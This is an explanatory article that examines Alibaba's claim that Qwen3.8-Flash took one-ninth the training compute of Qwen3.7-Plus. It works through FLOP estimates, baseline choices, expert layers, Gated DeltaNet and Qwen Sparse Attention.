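# Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.8-Flash cost one-ninth as much to train as Qwen3.7-Plus

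## What Alibaba said about the training cost of Qwen3.8-Flash

Qwen3.8-Flash is a large language model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba released it on 26 August 2026 as a paid service and said it had cost about one-ninth as much to train as Qwen3.7-Plus, an older and larger Alibaba model. The company's Qwen team also published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, for download under the name Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

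The one-ninth is a ratio of arithmetic operations. Alibaba did not say how much money either model cost.

### What training consists of, and how to measure it

A language model works on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes these probabilities using a fixed set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random and are set during training.

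The computation passes through a stack of layers. Flash-Next has 48, according to the model card (the specification sheet that accompanies the weights) reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, a repackaged version of the download. The model represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, and every layer revises that list in two steps. The first step brings in information from earlier in the text. The standard method is attention, in which the layer scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one and takes a weighted mix of their contents. Because each token is compared with every token before it, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

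The second step works on each token separately and contains most of the parameters. In a mixture of experts, the design that both Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus use, this step consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Flash-Next has 512 experts per layer. Each token goes through ten that the router picks and one more that all tokens share. The parameters used to compute a given token are called activated parameters, and they largely determine how much arithmetic the token requires. The total number of parameters matters more for memory, since experts that one token doesn't use must still be available for the next.

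In training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and a program checks the prediction against the token that follows. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model gave every right token a probability of 1. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen team's technical paper, reports final losses near 1.6 for several of the smaller test models, which corresponds to a probability of about one in five for the right token. After each batch of text, a rule called the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

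Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training is the long main run on general text. Continued pre-training extends that run, often with long documents. For Flash-Next, the final part of continued pre-training used about 200 billion tokens, in sequences of 256,000 tokens each. These two stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in doing what a user asks. Post-training then tunes the base model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, and customers normally use the resulting model.

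There are three common ways to measure training cost, and much of the confusion about Alibaba's claim comes from mixing them up. The first is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single additions and multiplications. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) The second is GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The third is money. For example, a hypothetical company that rents 1,000 processors for ten days at $2 an hour each uses 240,000 GPU-hours and pays $480,000. With faster chips it could do the same FLOPs in fewer hours, and with a better contract it could pay less for the same hours. A ratio in one unit therefore carries over to another only if the chips, how efficiently the software uses them, and the prices stay the same.

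### The two models

| | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the main network | 125 billion | 397 billion |
| Activated per token | 6 billion | 17 billion |
| Separate n-gram table | 51 billion | none |

In the last row, an n-gram is a short run of consecutive tokens, here two or three. Flash-Next has a table of stored vectors for these runs, with 20 million entries according to the model card, and looks up the relevant ones as it processes text. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, so the table adds parameters without adding much computation. The table can also be stored in the host computer's ordinary memory rather than on the accelerator chip.

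Flash-Next looks larger if its n-gram table is counted, and whether to count it is partly a matter of taste. With the table, the model has 176 billion parameters, and a module that drafts several tokens ahead adds another 4 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, lists the standard weights in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number, so the total of 180 billion parameters should take up 360 gigabytes. DataNorth AI's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* gives the same size for the repository. Alibaba's Chinese press text describes Qwen3.7-Plus as three times the size of the new model. This is right for the main networks, but with the n-gram table included, the older model is about 2.3 times as large.

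On the model card, the Qwen team calls Flash-Next an "experimental preview of the architecture that will underpin Qwen4", Alibaba's next family of models. According to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026), the team scheduled the release of the weights for 11 p.m. Beijing time on 26 August and wanted the early release to give outside developers time to prepare. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post by the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, likens the release to Qwen3-Next, which previewed the Qwen3.5 series in the same way. Alibaba claimed a training cost of about one-tenth for Qwen3-Next, against a different baseline. The cost claim for Flash-Next therefore also promotes models that do not exist yet. Alibaba can hope to repeat the saving in Qwen4 if it comes from the architecture, but the implications for Qwen4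 are less clear if it comes mostly from training a smaller model on less text.

### The announcement and its wording

Alibaba made the claim in several places on the same day, and not always in the same words.

The most widely repeated English version of the claim came from a statement on social media. OODA Loop's news brief, *Alibaba's Qwen launches Qwen3.8-Flash AI model with lower training costs*, reports it as "about one-ninth of the training cost" of Qwen3.7-Plus. The Qwen team's release post is titled *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: A New Architecture, Towards Ultimate Cost-Efficiency*, and DataNorth AI reports the same ratio, attributing it to Alibaba. A Bloomberg story, which Deccan Chronicle ran the next day as *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026), is less specific, reporting that the new system "significantly reduces training and inferencing cost" (inferencing means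 running a finished model).

Chinese readers first saw the claim as a percentage. At 9:03 p.m. Beijing time, the portal Phoenix's technology desk, 凤凰网科技, published *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026), which says training cost fell by "nearly 90%" (近90%) against Qwen3.7-Plus. Half an hour later, 紫牛新闻 published much the same text as *全新架构，极致性价比！阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源* (2026). 凤凰网科技 introduces the figure with "according to Alibaba", while 紫牛新闻 gives it without attribution. Further down, 紫牛新闻 says in one sentence that the model finished training on "one-ninth of the resources" (九分之一的资源) and that its training cost fell by 90%, without the "nearly".

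The technical paper is the most exact of these documents. In the abstract, Qiu and colleagues write that the model took "roughly 1/9 the training FLOPs" of its predecessor, and they also give the ratio in FLOPs in the introduction, the evaluation and the conclusion. They write "roughly a ninth of the training cost" instead only once, at the end of a passage on training stability.

| Wording | Where it appears | What remains of the Qwen3.7-Plus figure |
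|---|---|---|
| "about one-ninth of the training cost" | Social media statement, as reported by OODA Loop | 11.1% |
| "nearly 90%" lower training cost | 凤凰网科技 and 紫牛新闻 | a little over 10% |
| "one-ninth of the resources" | 紫牛新闻 | 11.1% |
| training cost cut by 90% | 紫牛新闻 | 10% |
| "roughly 1/9 the training FLOPs" | *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* | 11.1% |

One-ninth is a cut of 88.9%, so "nearly 90%" is fair and a flat 90% rounds in Alibaba's favour. The difference between cost, resources and FLOPs matters more. Alibaba shows how it reached one-ninth only for FLOPs: about a third of the activated parameters times about a third of the training tokens. Nothing in the press text or the paper indicates a separate calculation in yuan or GPU-hours, so "training cost" most likely refers to the FLOP ratio. That shorthand is common in the field, but a reader of business news will take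 "cost" to mean money spent.

Alibaba has not disclosed what it spent to train either model. The press text, the model card and the paper give no sum of money and no count of GPU-hours. Qiu and colleagues give the ratio of training tokens between the two models, but not the totals. The yuan figures in the announcement, 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens, are prices to customers and do not directly show what Alibaba spent on training. The figure of more than 380 billion yuan in Deccan Chronicle does not show this either, because it is Alibaba's three-year pledge for AI development and infrastructure as a whole.

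### Misreadings in the coverage

Alibaba compared the training cost of Qwen3.8-Flash only with that of Qwen3.7-Plus, another Alibaba model. Pandaily's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.8-Flash* has "One-Ninth Training Cost" in its headline but mentions Qwen3.7-Plus only in the summary underneath. In the Chinese press text, the sentence before the training claim says Flash beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the sentence containing the claim adds that Flash is priced below DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a competing Chinese model. A hurried reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that Alibaba had claimed to train Flash for a ninth of what Anthropic or DeepSeek spent.

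The one-ninth figure compares Qwen3.8-Flash with Qwen3.7-Plus. Qiu and colleagues give no such ratio for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that is also in the technical paper's results table and uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token. The figure refers to the number of operations, not to training time. A ninth of the operations would take a ninth of the days only on the same number of equally busy chips, and Alibaba has not said how many chips it used for Qwen3.8-Flash or Qwen3.7-Plus.

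Some press coverage also makes smaller errors about the model itself. TNW's *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) describes the n-gram table as indexed by fragments of two and three characters. The entries actually stand for sequences of two and three tokens, and a single token is often a whole word. Deccan Chronicle defines parameters as "a measure of a model's sophistication", but they measure size. By that definition, Flash would be less than a third as sophisticated as Qwen3.7-Plus, though Alibaba says the two perform about equally well.

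Alibaba also overstates how new the architecture is, calling it completely different from that of every earlier Qwen model in the text printed by 紫牛新闻. LMSYS notes that Qwen models since Qwen3.5 have combined attention with Gated DeltaNet, a layer that keeps a fixed-size memory of the text so far, and three of every four layers in Flash-Next are still of that kind. The design around those layers did change, but Alibaba credits the whole fall in training cost to a sweeping renewal of architecture and training. The ratio alone cannot establish that, because any model with fewer activated parameters and less training text would need fewer operations, whatever its design.

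华尔街见闻's *实测比DeepSeek便宜的Qwen 3.8 Flash，卷飞了*, a hands-on review by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that Flash cut the activated parameters to a third and the training cost to a ninth. Both figures match Alibaba's. The training cost fell further than the activated parameters because Flash-Next also trained on about a third as many tokens. A reader who sees only the two figures may well credit the new architecture with the difference.

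## How the one-ninth figure is calculated

Qiu and colleagues don't print the formula that lets them multiply a third of the activated parameters by a third of the tokens, but it is almost certainly the standard estimate of training computation:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × activated parameters × training tokens

Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularised this estimate in 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which the Qwen team cites for its own scaling work.

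### Where the 6 comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies each weight in a matrix by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. This takes two operations per weight for each token.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. It goes through the layers in reverse and does two multiplications at every matrix, each the same size as the one in the forward pass. One finds how the loss depends on the weights, which the optimizer uses to update them. The other finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculation for the layer before it. Each multiplication takes two operations per weight, so the backward pass takes four, and the two passes together take six.

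The formula uses activated parameters because experts that the router doesn't pick for a token do no arithmetic on it. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models to solve visual puzzles, counts 120.8 billion parameters in the experts that Flash-Next's router chooses from. Only about 2.4 billion of these, 10 experts in every 512, are used for each token.

### The ratio

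To compare two models, divide one estimate by the other. The 6 cancels, which leaves

6/17 × 1/3 = 0.353 × 0.333 = 0.118, or about 1/8.5.

The Qwen team got one-ninth by rounding 6/17 to a third before multiplying. Without that rounding, the result is about 6% higher, a small difference for a figure the team calls rough. The inputs are also rounded. If "6 billion" can mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5 billion, "17 billion" from 16.5 to 17.5 billion, and "a third" of the tokens from 30% to 37%, the ratio could lie anywhere between 1/7 and 1/10.6. One-ninth is well inside that range, but the published numbers are too imprecise to support a second digit.

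The two fractions are nearly equal, so Flash-Next saw only about 6% fewer tokens per activated parameter than Qwen3.7-Plus did. Making a model a third the size while keeping tokens per parameter constant cuts the computation to a ninth, because the parameter count and the token count both fall to a third. This calculation doesn't explain how the smaller model could still perform about as well.

### Token counts

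The ratio stays the same if both models' token counts change by the same factor. If Qwen3.7-Plus trained on 36 trillion tokens and Flash-Next on 12 trillion, the formula gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for Qwen3.7-Plus and 4.3 × 10²³ for Flash-Next. With 60 trillion and 20 trillion tokens, both results are two-thirds higher and the ratio is still 1/8.5.

Those totals are hypothetical. The nearest published figure is for Qwen3, an earlier generation, which trained on about 36 trillion tokens according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement of the next generation, *Qwen3.5*, gives no total, only a "significantly larger scale" of text and image tokens than Qwen3. Its May announcement, *Qwen3.7*, covers training the model to act as an agent and has nothing on pre-training. If Qwen3.7-Plus trained on at least as many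 tokens as Qwen3.5, then reasonable floors are 36 trillion for Qwen3.7-Plus and 12 trillion for Flash-Next. These floors are inferences, and an absolute FLOP figure based on them could easily be too low by half.

Token counts are only comparable if both models split text into tokens in the same way. Alibaba Cloud enlarged the vocabulary from 150,000 tokens in Qwen3 to 250,000 in Qwen3.5, and reports that this made encoding 10 to 60% more efficient in most languages, so the same text became fewer tokens. Flash-Next has the same vocabulary size as Qwen3.5, 248,320 entries with padding. If Qwen3.7-Plus kept that vocabulary, a third of the tokens means roughly a third of the training data.

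### What the formula leaves out

The rule of six operations per activated parameter doesn't count some of the arithmetic. The model card, as Unsloth reproduces it, lists enough dimensions to estimate how much. The percentages below compare each uncounted item with the arithmetic that the rule counts for Flash-Next.

| Item | Extra arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Full attention, sequences of 4,000 tokens | 5% |
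| Full attention, sequences of 32,000 tokens | 40% |
| Full attention, sequences of 256,000 tokens | 320% |
| Sparse attention, sequences of 256,000 tokens | 8% |
| Memory updates in the Gated DeltaNet layers | about 2% |
| Gated residual's projections, if outside the 6 billion | 11% |
| Multi-token prediction, one extra token ahead | 13% |
| The optimizer's own matrix arithmetic | under 1% |
| Lookups in the n-gram table | close to zero |

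The formula's largest omission is attention, which compares each token with earlier tokens. This comparison uses no parameters, so the formula doesn't count it. Only 12 of Flash-Next's 48 layers do this, but at 256,000 tokens, full attention in those 12 layers would take about three times as much arithmetic as everything the formula counts.

The Qwen team avoided most of that extra computation by switching those layers to Qwen Sparse Attention, which uses only the most relevant small blocks of earlier text, for the final 200 billion tokens of continued pre-training at that length. Full attention would have added as much arithmetic to this stage as ordinary training on about 640 billion more tokens, or about 5% of a 12-trillion-token run, whereas sparse attention added the equivalent of fewer than 20 billion.

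The effect of medium sequence lengths is harder to judge, because Alibaba has not said how long the sequences were in the main run. In one architecture experiment, the team trained first at 4,000 tokens and then at 32,000. Attention adds compute for Qwen3.7-Plus too, so it changes the ratio only if it adds proportionally more for one model than the other. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is the same size as Qwen3.7-Plus, has 60 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, according to Qwen's model card. If Qwen3.7-Plus has the same shape, its attention probably takes one and a half to two times as much compute as Flash-Next's, while it activates 2.8 times as many parameters. Training both models entirely at 32,000 tokens would then bring the ratio to around 1/7.5, while training at 4,000 tokens would hardly change it.

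The stated 6 billion activated parameters may not include the gated residual, Qwen's widened version of the path that carries information between layers. Its projections are ordinary weight matrices, so the formula handles them correctly if the 6 billion includes them. The experts, attention and Gated DeltaNet layers come to about 5.4 billion activated parameters. The output layer, which turns the model's final numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, adds 0.64 billion, and the gated residual adds 0.63 billion. The stated 6 billion can include either of these but not both. Counting both gives 6.6 billion and a ratio of about 1/7.7.

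The module that drafts tokens ahead, used for multi-token prediction, has 4 billion parameters. As *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* notes, it is itself a mixture of 512 experts, so most of it is idle for any one token. Adding all its parameters to the activated count would therefore be a mistake, and would bring the ratio to about one-fifth. For each extra token predicted, the module adds roughly the computation of one more layer and another pass through the output layer. Qwen3.5 also used multi-token prediction, and if Qwen3.7-Plus kept it, predicting one extra token moves the ratio only to about 1/8.1. The model card mentions training with several steps but doesn't give the number.

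The remaining items, including the n-gram lookups, are too small to matter. Muon, the optimizer that Flash-Next uses for most of its weights, does extra matrix arithmetic at every update, but each update covers millions of tokens, so this adds little computation per token. The estimate in the table assumes 8.4 million tokens per update, a batch size the team used for a somewhat larger test model.

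Most of these corrections raise the ratio, because the overheads are proportionally larger for a small model. With the gated residual, one-step prediction and 32,000-token attention all included, the ratio is still only about one-seventh. Alibaba's figure therefore somewhat understates Flash's relative training cost, but the formula's omissions don't undermine the figure.

### Which model is the baseline?

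The 17 billion activated parameters and the token count both depend on which model is the baseline, and the technical paper is not entirely consistent about this. The introduction compares Flash-Next with "the previous generation's 397B-A17B flagship" and cites the Qwen3.5 announcement, but the results table at the end lists Qwen3.7-Plus-Base. "Flagship" suits the Qwen3.5 model better, since it was the first open model of its series, while Qwen3.7-Plus ranked below Qwen3.7-Max.

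Alibaba could have trained Qwen3.7-Plus from scratch or continued training from the Qwen3.5 weights, and it did not say which in its announcements. The choice doesn't affect the parameter half of the ratio, because the two models have the same total and activated sizes, but it might affect the token half. According to TMTPOST's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.7-Plus Multimodal AI Agent Model* (2026), Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Plus on 2 June, less than four months after Qwen3.5. The short gap and identical sizes suggest that Alibaba continued from the Qwen3.5 weights. It has also done this before. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an audio and video model that started from Qwen3.5 and then trained on about 4 trillion more tokens.

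Benchmark scores don't settle the baseline's identity either. Alibaba Cloud published results for the Qwen3.5 base model in February, and 12 of the tests also appear in the August paper. Qwen3.5 scores higher than Qwen3.7-Plus-Base on eight of the 12, including SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, where it scored 58.0 against 48.4. A successor is unlikely to be that much worse, so the team probably changed how it ran or scored the tests. The baseline's identity still matters here, because Flash-Next would beat the February scores on only two of the 12 tests.

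If Qwen3.7-Plus is a continuation, its token count may be cumulative. Say Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on 36 trillion tokens and then added 4 trillion to make Qwen3.7-Plus. There are at least three ways to do the sum:

- Alibaba may have counted all 40 trillion. A third of that is 13.3 trillion for Flash-Next, and the ratio is 1/8.5 as before.
- Alibaba may have counted only the original 36 trillion. Flash-Next then saw 12 trillion, and against the full history of Qwen3.7-Plus the ratio improves to 1/9.4.
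- One could compare Flash-Next with the update alone. At 13.3 trillion tokens, Flash-Next would have taken about 18% *more* computation than the 4 trillion tokens that turned Qwen3.5 into Qwen3.7-Plus.

Counting the full training history is fairer, since the update would have been impossible without the first run. Flash-Next did not build on an earlier model. Its architecture is different, and the paper plots its loss from the first token onwards. But the last item shows that a cost ratio between two finished models is a poor guide to a company's budget, because improving an existing model can be cheaper than training a much smaller one from scratch.

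### Other baselines

Qwen3.7-Plus belongs to a larger product tier than Flash, so some of the saving comes from comparing a small model with a big one. The table gives Flash-Next's training computation as a percentage of the computation for each of several possible baselines. Alibaba has published a token ratio only for Qwen3.7-Plus, so the table shows results for each baseline if it was trained on as many tokens as Flash-Next and if it was trained on three times as many.

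| Baseline | Activated parameters | Same tokens | Three times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 95 billion | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17 billion | 35% | 12% (Alibaba's case) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 200% | 67% |

Qwen released the weights of the top model on 12 August, two weeks before Flash-Next. Alibaba might have advertised a training cost one-fiftieth of that model's, but readers would have learned nothing about the architecture from that comparison.

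Qwen3.8-27B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so training it takes 1.6 times as much compute per token as training Qwen3.7-Plus, which has almost 15 times as many parameters. If Qwen3.8-27B was trained on twice as many tokens as Flash-Next, Alibaba could have quoted one-ninth against this model too. Flash-Next also beats it on all 14 of the base-model tests in the paper. Alibaba could therefore have made a strong claim within the same generation, but it would have had to disclose another token ratio.

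Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is the closest match in total size. Flash-Next activates 40% fewer parameters, so it would have to train on about a third as many tokens to cost one-fifth as much. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates 3 billion parameters, may be the nearest stand-in for an earlier Flash model. Flash-Next needs twice as much computation per token as that model, so it cost more to train unless it used fewer than half as many tokens.

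### Alibaba's reason for the choice

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes the team's goal as keeping the quality of Qwen3.7-Plus, a 397-billion-parameter model, "at a fraction of its compute budget". The two base models score about the same on the team's own tests, so Qwen3.7-Plus is a sensible baseline for comparing training costs.

However, a comparison at equal quality across generations reflects everything that changed between them, including the training data. Alibaba Cloud made a similar comparison in February, when it reported that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B matched the base version of Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. It credited the result to more training tokens and stricter data filtering, and the newer model had neither a gated residual nor an n-gram table. To isolate the effect of the new architecture, Alibaba would need to train a model of Flash-Next's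 size with the old design on the same data. The closest published model is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which the team left out of its results table.

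## Less computation per token: sparse experts and cheaper attention

Flash-Next uses sparse expert layers, Gated DeltaNet and Qwen Sparse Attention to reduce the computation per token. Alibaba already used the first two in Qwen3.5, so Qwen3.7-Plus almost certainly has them too. Only Qwen Sparse Attention is new, and the Qwen team switched it on near the end of training. All three make Flash-Next cheaper to train for its size, but they account for little of the difference in cost between it and Qwen3.7-Plus.

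### The expert layers

A token arrives at an expert layer as a list of 2,560 numbers. The router multiplies the list by a matrix with one row per expert, which produces 512 scores, and turns the ten highest into weights. Each of the ten top-scoring experts then does the same calculation on the list with its own parameters. It projects the list down to two lists of 640 numbers, passes one through a simple non-linear function, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and projects the result back up to 2,560 numbers. The layer multiplies each of the ten outputs by its weight, adds them up, and then adds the output of the shared expert.

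Each of the 48 layers has its own router and its own 512 experts, so the token goes through this selection 48 times. Training adjusts the routers along with the rest of the model. Any division of labour among the experts develops because it lowers the loss, not because anyone assigns them subjects.

Each expert has three matrices with 2,560 × 640 entries each, or 4.9 million parameters in total. Eleven experts in each of 48 layers have 2.6 billion parameters, a little under half of the 6 billion activated. A user who examined the model's files and posted the results on Qwen's download page got the same figure. If every token went through all 512 experts, the model would activate about 124 billion parameters, and training would take about 20 times as much arithmetic per token.

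The idle experts still take up memory. At two bytes per parameter, the experts occupy about 242 gigabytes, of which one token uses about 5. Training needs far more, because the computer also stores a gradient for each parameter, the optimizer's running average and usually a more precise copy of the parameter. A common setup uses 14 bytes per parameter in total, or 1.7 terabytes for the experts alone.

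During inference, slower storage can hold most of this. In *Millie 2*, Krause (2026) compressed Flash-Next to 56 gigabytes and ran it on an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory, at about 14 tokens per second. The phone keeps the experts in flash storage and starts loading those a later layer will probably use while an earlier layer is still computing. To make this fast enough, Krause had to favour experts already in memory and retrain part of the compressed model under that restriction. This method would not help much in training, where a batch contains millions of tokens, which together use practically every expert.

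Developers therefore spread the experts over many chips. Each token's list of 2,560 numbers has to be sent to the chips that hold its ten experts, and the results have to be sent back. At two bytes per number, one copy of the list is about 5 kilobytes. If all ten experts are on other chips, each layer moves about 100 kilobytes per token, and 48 layers move about 5 megabytes. The backward pass moves roughly as much again, so one update on a batch of 8.4 million tokens could involve about 80 terabytes of traffic, though good placement of the experts reduces this. NVIDIA promotes its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with 130 terabytes per second of internal bandwidth, partly on the grounds that ordinary networks slow expert traffic down.

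Sparse routing also limits each expert's training data, since a routed expert processes only one token in 51 on average. If Flash-Next trained on 12 trillion tokens, the average expert learned from about 230 billion of them.

None of this is new in Flash-Next. The table compares it with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has the same total and activated parameter counts as Qwen3.7-Plus. The dimensions for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B come from Qwen's model card.

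| | Flash-Next | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 60 |
| Numbers per token | 2,560 | 4,096 |
| Experts per layer | 512 | 512 |
| Experts used per token | 10 + 1 shared | 10 + 1 shared |
| Width of each expert | 640 | 1,024 |
| Activated expert parameters | 2.6 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer | 3 | 3 |

Both models use the same share of their experts. Flash-Next activates 0.31 times as many expert parameters (48/60 × 2,560/4,096 × 640/1,024) because it has fewer and narrower layers. Across the whole main network, Flash-Next is slightly less sparse, activating 4.8% of its parameters compared with the larger model's 4.3%. The fall from 17 to 6 billion activated parameters, a factor of about 2.8 in Alibaba's ninefold ratio, therefore comes from a smaller model and not from a sparser design.

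Traffic between chips fell less than the arithmetic did. It depends on the number of layers and the length of each token's list, and going by those dimensions it only halved. Flash-Next therefore moves about 40% more data between chips per operation than a model with the older dimensions would. Unless the team found ways to keep the chips computing during the extra transfers, a ninth of the operations would take somewhat more than a ninth of the GPU-hours.

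The big increase in sparsity came in 2025 with Qwen3-Next. *Qwen3-Next Accelerates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba raised the number of experts from 128 to 512 without changing the number of activated parameters. The extra experts gave the model more capacity with about the same arithmetic per token.

### Gated DeltaNet

In standard attention, each layer stores a key and a value for every token. The layer computes a query from the current token, compares it with every stored key, and retrieves content from the values whose keys match. The total work therefore grows with the square of the text's length.

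Gated DeltaNet (GDN) replaces the record with a memory of fixed size. In Flash-Next, each GDN layer has 48 separate memories, and each is a table of 128 by 128 numbers. For every token the layer computes a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, along with a decay α and a write strength β, which both lie between 0 and 1. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the following steps for one memory *S*:

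1. Decay everything in the memory a little: S′ = αS.
2. Look up the value stored under the new key, and subtract it from the new value to get the error: e = v − S′ᵀk.
3. Write part of the error under that key: S = S′ + βkeᵀ.
4. Read the updated memory with the query: y = Sᵀq.

Suppose the memory holds the value 10 under some key, and a new token has the same key with the value 4. With α = 0.9, the stored value first decays to 9. The error is 4 − 9 = −5. With β = 0.5, the layer adds half of this error, so the stored value becomes 6.5. With β = 1, it would become exactly 4.

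GDN corrects the old entry, whereas simpler kinds of linear attention skip the lookup and add each new value to the memory. In the example, they would store 14 (without decay), and the value for a recurring key would keep growing. The model learns how to set α and β from the current token, so it can clear the memory quickly when the subject changes or keep one fact for a long time.

However, a fixed 128-by-128 table can hold at most 128 values without mixing them up, because a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 directions at right angles to each other. When it stores more, keys overlap and a lookup returns a blend of values. GDN may therefore keep the gist of a long report but lose an invoice number from page 40.

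In return, the computation per token stays constant. A text of 256,000 tokens is 64 times as long as one of 4,000, so GDN does 64 times as much computation on it. Full attention compares roughly 4,000 times as many pairs of tokens, about 33 billion instead of about 8 million. GDN also saves memory on long texts, because its 48 tables together contain only as many numbers as one of Flash-Next's attention layers stores for 768 tokens.

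The Qwen team arranges the model's 48 layers in 12 groups, each with three GDN layers followed by one attention layer. Every layer has its own set of experts. The GDN layers do most of the mixing between tokens with little computation, and the attention layers can still retrieve an exact detail from far back in the text. The attention layers also keep their position encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text. Removing it made little difference during pre-training, but after post-training the model without it was much more likely to never stop generating.

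To test the layout, the team trained three versions of a 28-layer model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them activated. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used full attention in one layer out of four. In the remaining layers, one used GDN and the other used sliding-window attention, which limits each token to a window of 128 tokens. Each version trained on 400 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000, then on 80 billion in sequences of 32,000. The table shows each version's average score over nine benchmarks and its individual scores on three of them: MATH, which tests mathematics, and MultiPL-E and EvalPlus, which test programming.

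| Design | Average | MATH | MultiPL-E | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.87 | 49.40 | 39.73 | 51.01 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 51.15 | 45.48 | 41.93 | 52.12 |
| GDN hybrid | 53.81 | 53.98 | 47.48 | 49.71 |

The GDN hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine benchmarks and the sliding-window hybrid on seven. GDN has gates and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, and with Flash-Next's dimensions a GDN layer contains about 16% more weights than an attention layer. These differences may help explain how a layer that needs less computation won by four points. The two programming tests give conflicting results for GDN, so the individual scores are clearly noisy, and the paper reports only one checkpoint per design. Qiu and colleagues write that the results do not isolate which component causes each improvement. The experiment is good evidence that the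 hybrid loses nothing overall at this scale, but weaker evidence for a gain of any particular size.

GDN saves more arithmetic when training sequences are longer. A 48-layer model with Flash-Next's dimensions and full attention in every layer would take roughly 8% more arithmetic to train on 4,000-token sequences, and about 80% more on 32,000-token sequences. The one-ninth figure excludes this saving, but including it would hardly change the comparison, because Qwen3.5 already used full attention in only every fourth layer, according to SGLang's documentation.

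The software for GDN did improve. As written, GDN's recurrence processes tokens one at a time, which is slow on a GPU, so developers write kernels (small programs for the chip) that process many tokens at once. The team's FlashQLA kernels run GDN's forward pass two to three times as fast as an existing open-source version, and the backward pass about twice as fast. Faster kernels save GPU-hours but don't reduce the number of operations counted in Alibaba's ratio. They speed up only the GDN calculation, and the paper doesn't report how much faster a whole training run became.

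### Qwen Sparse Attention

Because 36 layers use GDN, the 12 attention layers account for nearly all the growth in computation as texts get longer. Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) reduces the computation in these layers by running a rough search for the relevant parts of the text and then applying ordinary attention only to those parts.

A small extra network called the indexer does the searching. It computes a short key of 128 numbers for each token and averages these keys over blocks of four tokens, so that one key stands for the whole block. For the current token, it computes four short queries and compares each with the key of every completed block. The block's score is

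score = max(0, q₁·k) + max(0, q₂·k) + max(0, q₃·k) + max(0, q₄·k)

where *k* is the block's averaged key and *q*₁ to *q*₄ are the four queries. The layer selects the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens, and adds up to three tokens from the block still in progress. It then runs ordinary attention over these tokens with their full individual keys and values. The averages serve only for the search.

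At the 100,000th token of a text, for example, the indexer scores 25,000 blocks and the attention layer reads about 2% of the preceding tokens. In the first 2,048 tokens, the layer can select every block, so QSA leaves nothing out.

DSA, an earlier sparse attention design, scores every previous token separately, so its indexer's work grows with the square of the text length and becomes substantial on long texts. QSA searches by block, so it scores a quarter as many items, though its indexer's work still grows with the square of the length. QSA also doesn't shrink the stored keys and values. LMSYS explains that it adds a small index to them, and that the memory saving on long texts comes from the GDN layers.

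The team also tried letting two attention layers share one search. In a test model with 35 billion parameters, QSA matched full attention on long-text retrieval while cutting the estimated indexer time to a quarter of the original. Sharing the search cut that time only to half and did worse on retrieval. This is probably because three GDN layers separate one attention layer from the next, so the two attention layers often need different parts of the text.

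#### How the team trained it

The team trained Flash-Next to use QSA during continued pre-training, with sequences of 256,000 tokens. They first trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. Its training target came from the full attention layers. The team added up the attention each token received from all heads, took the highest total in each block, and trained the indexer to match the resulting distribution. Because the team took the highest total, a block with one important token still scores high when its other three tokens are unimportant.

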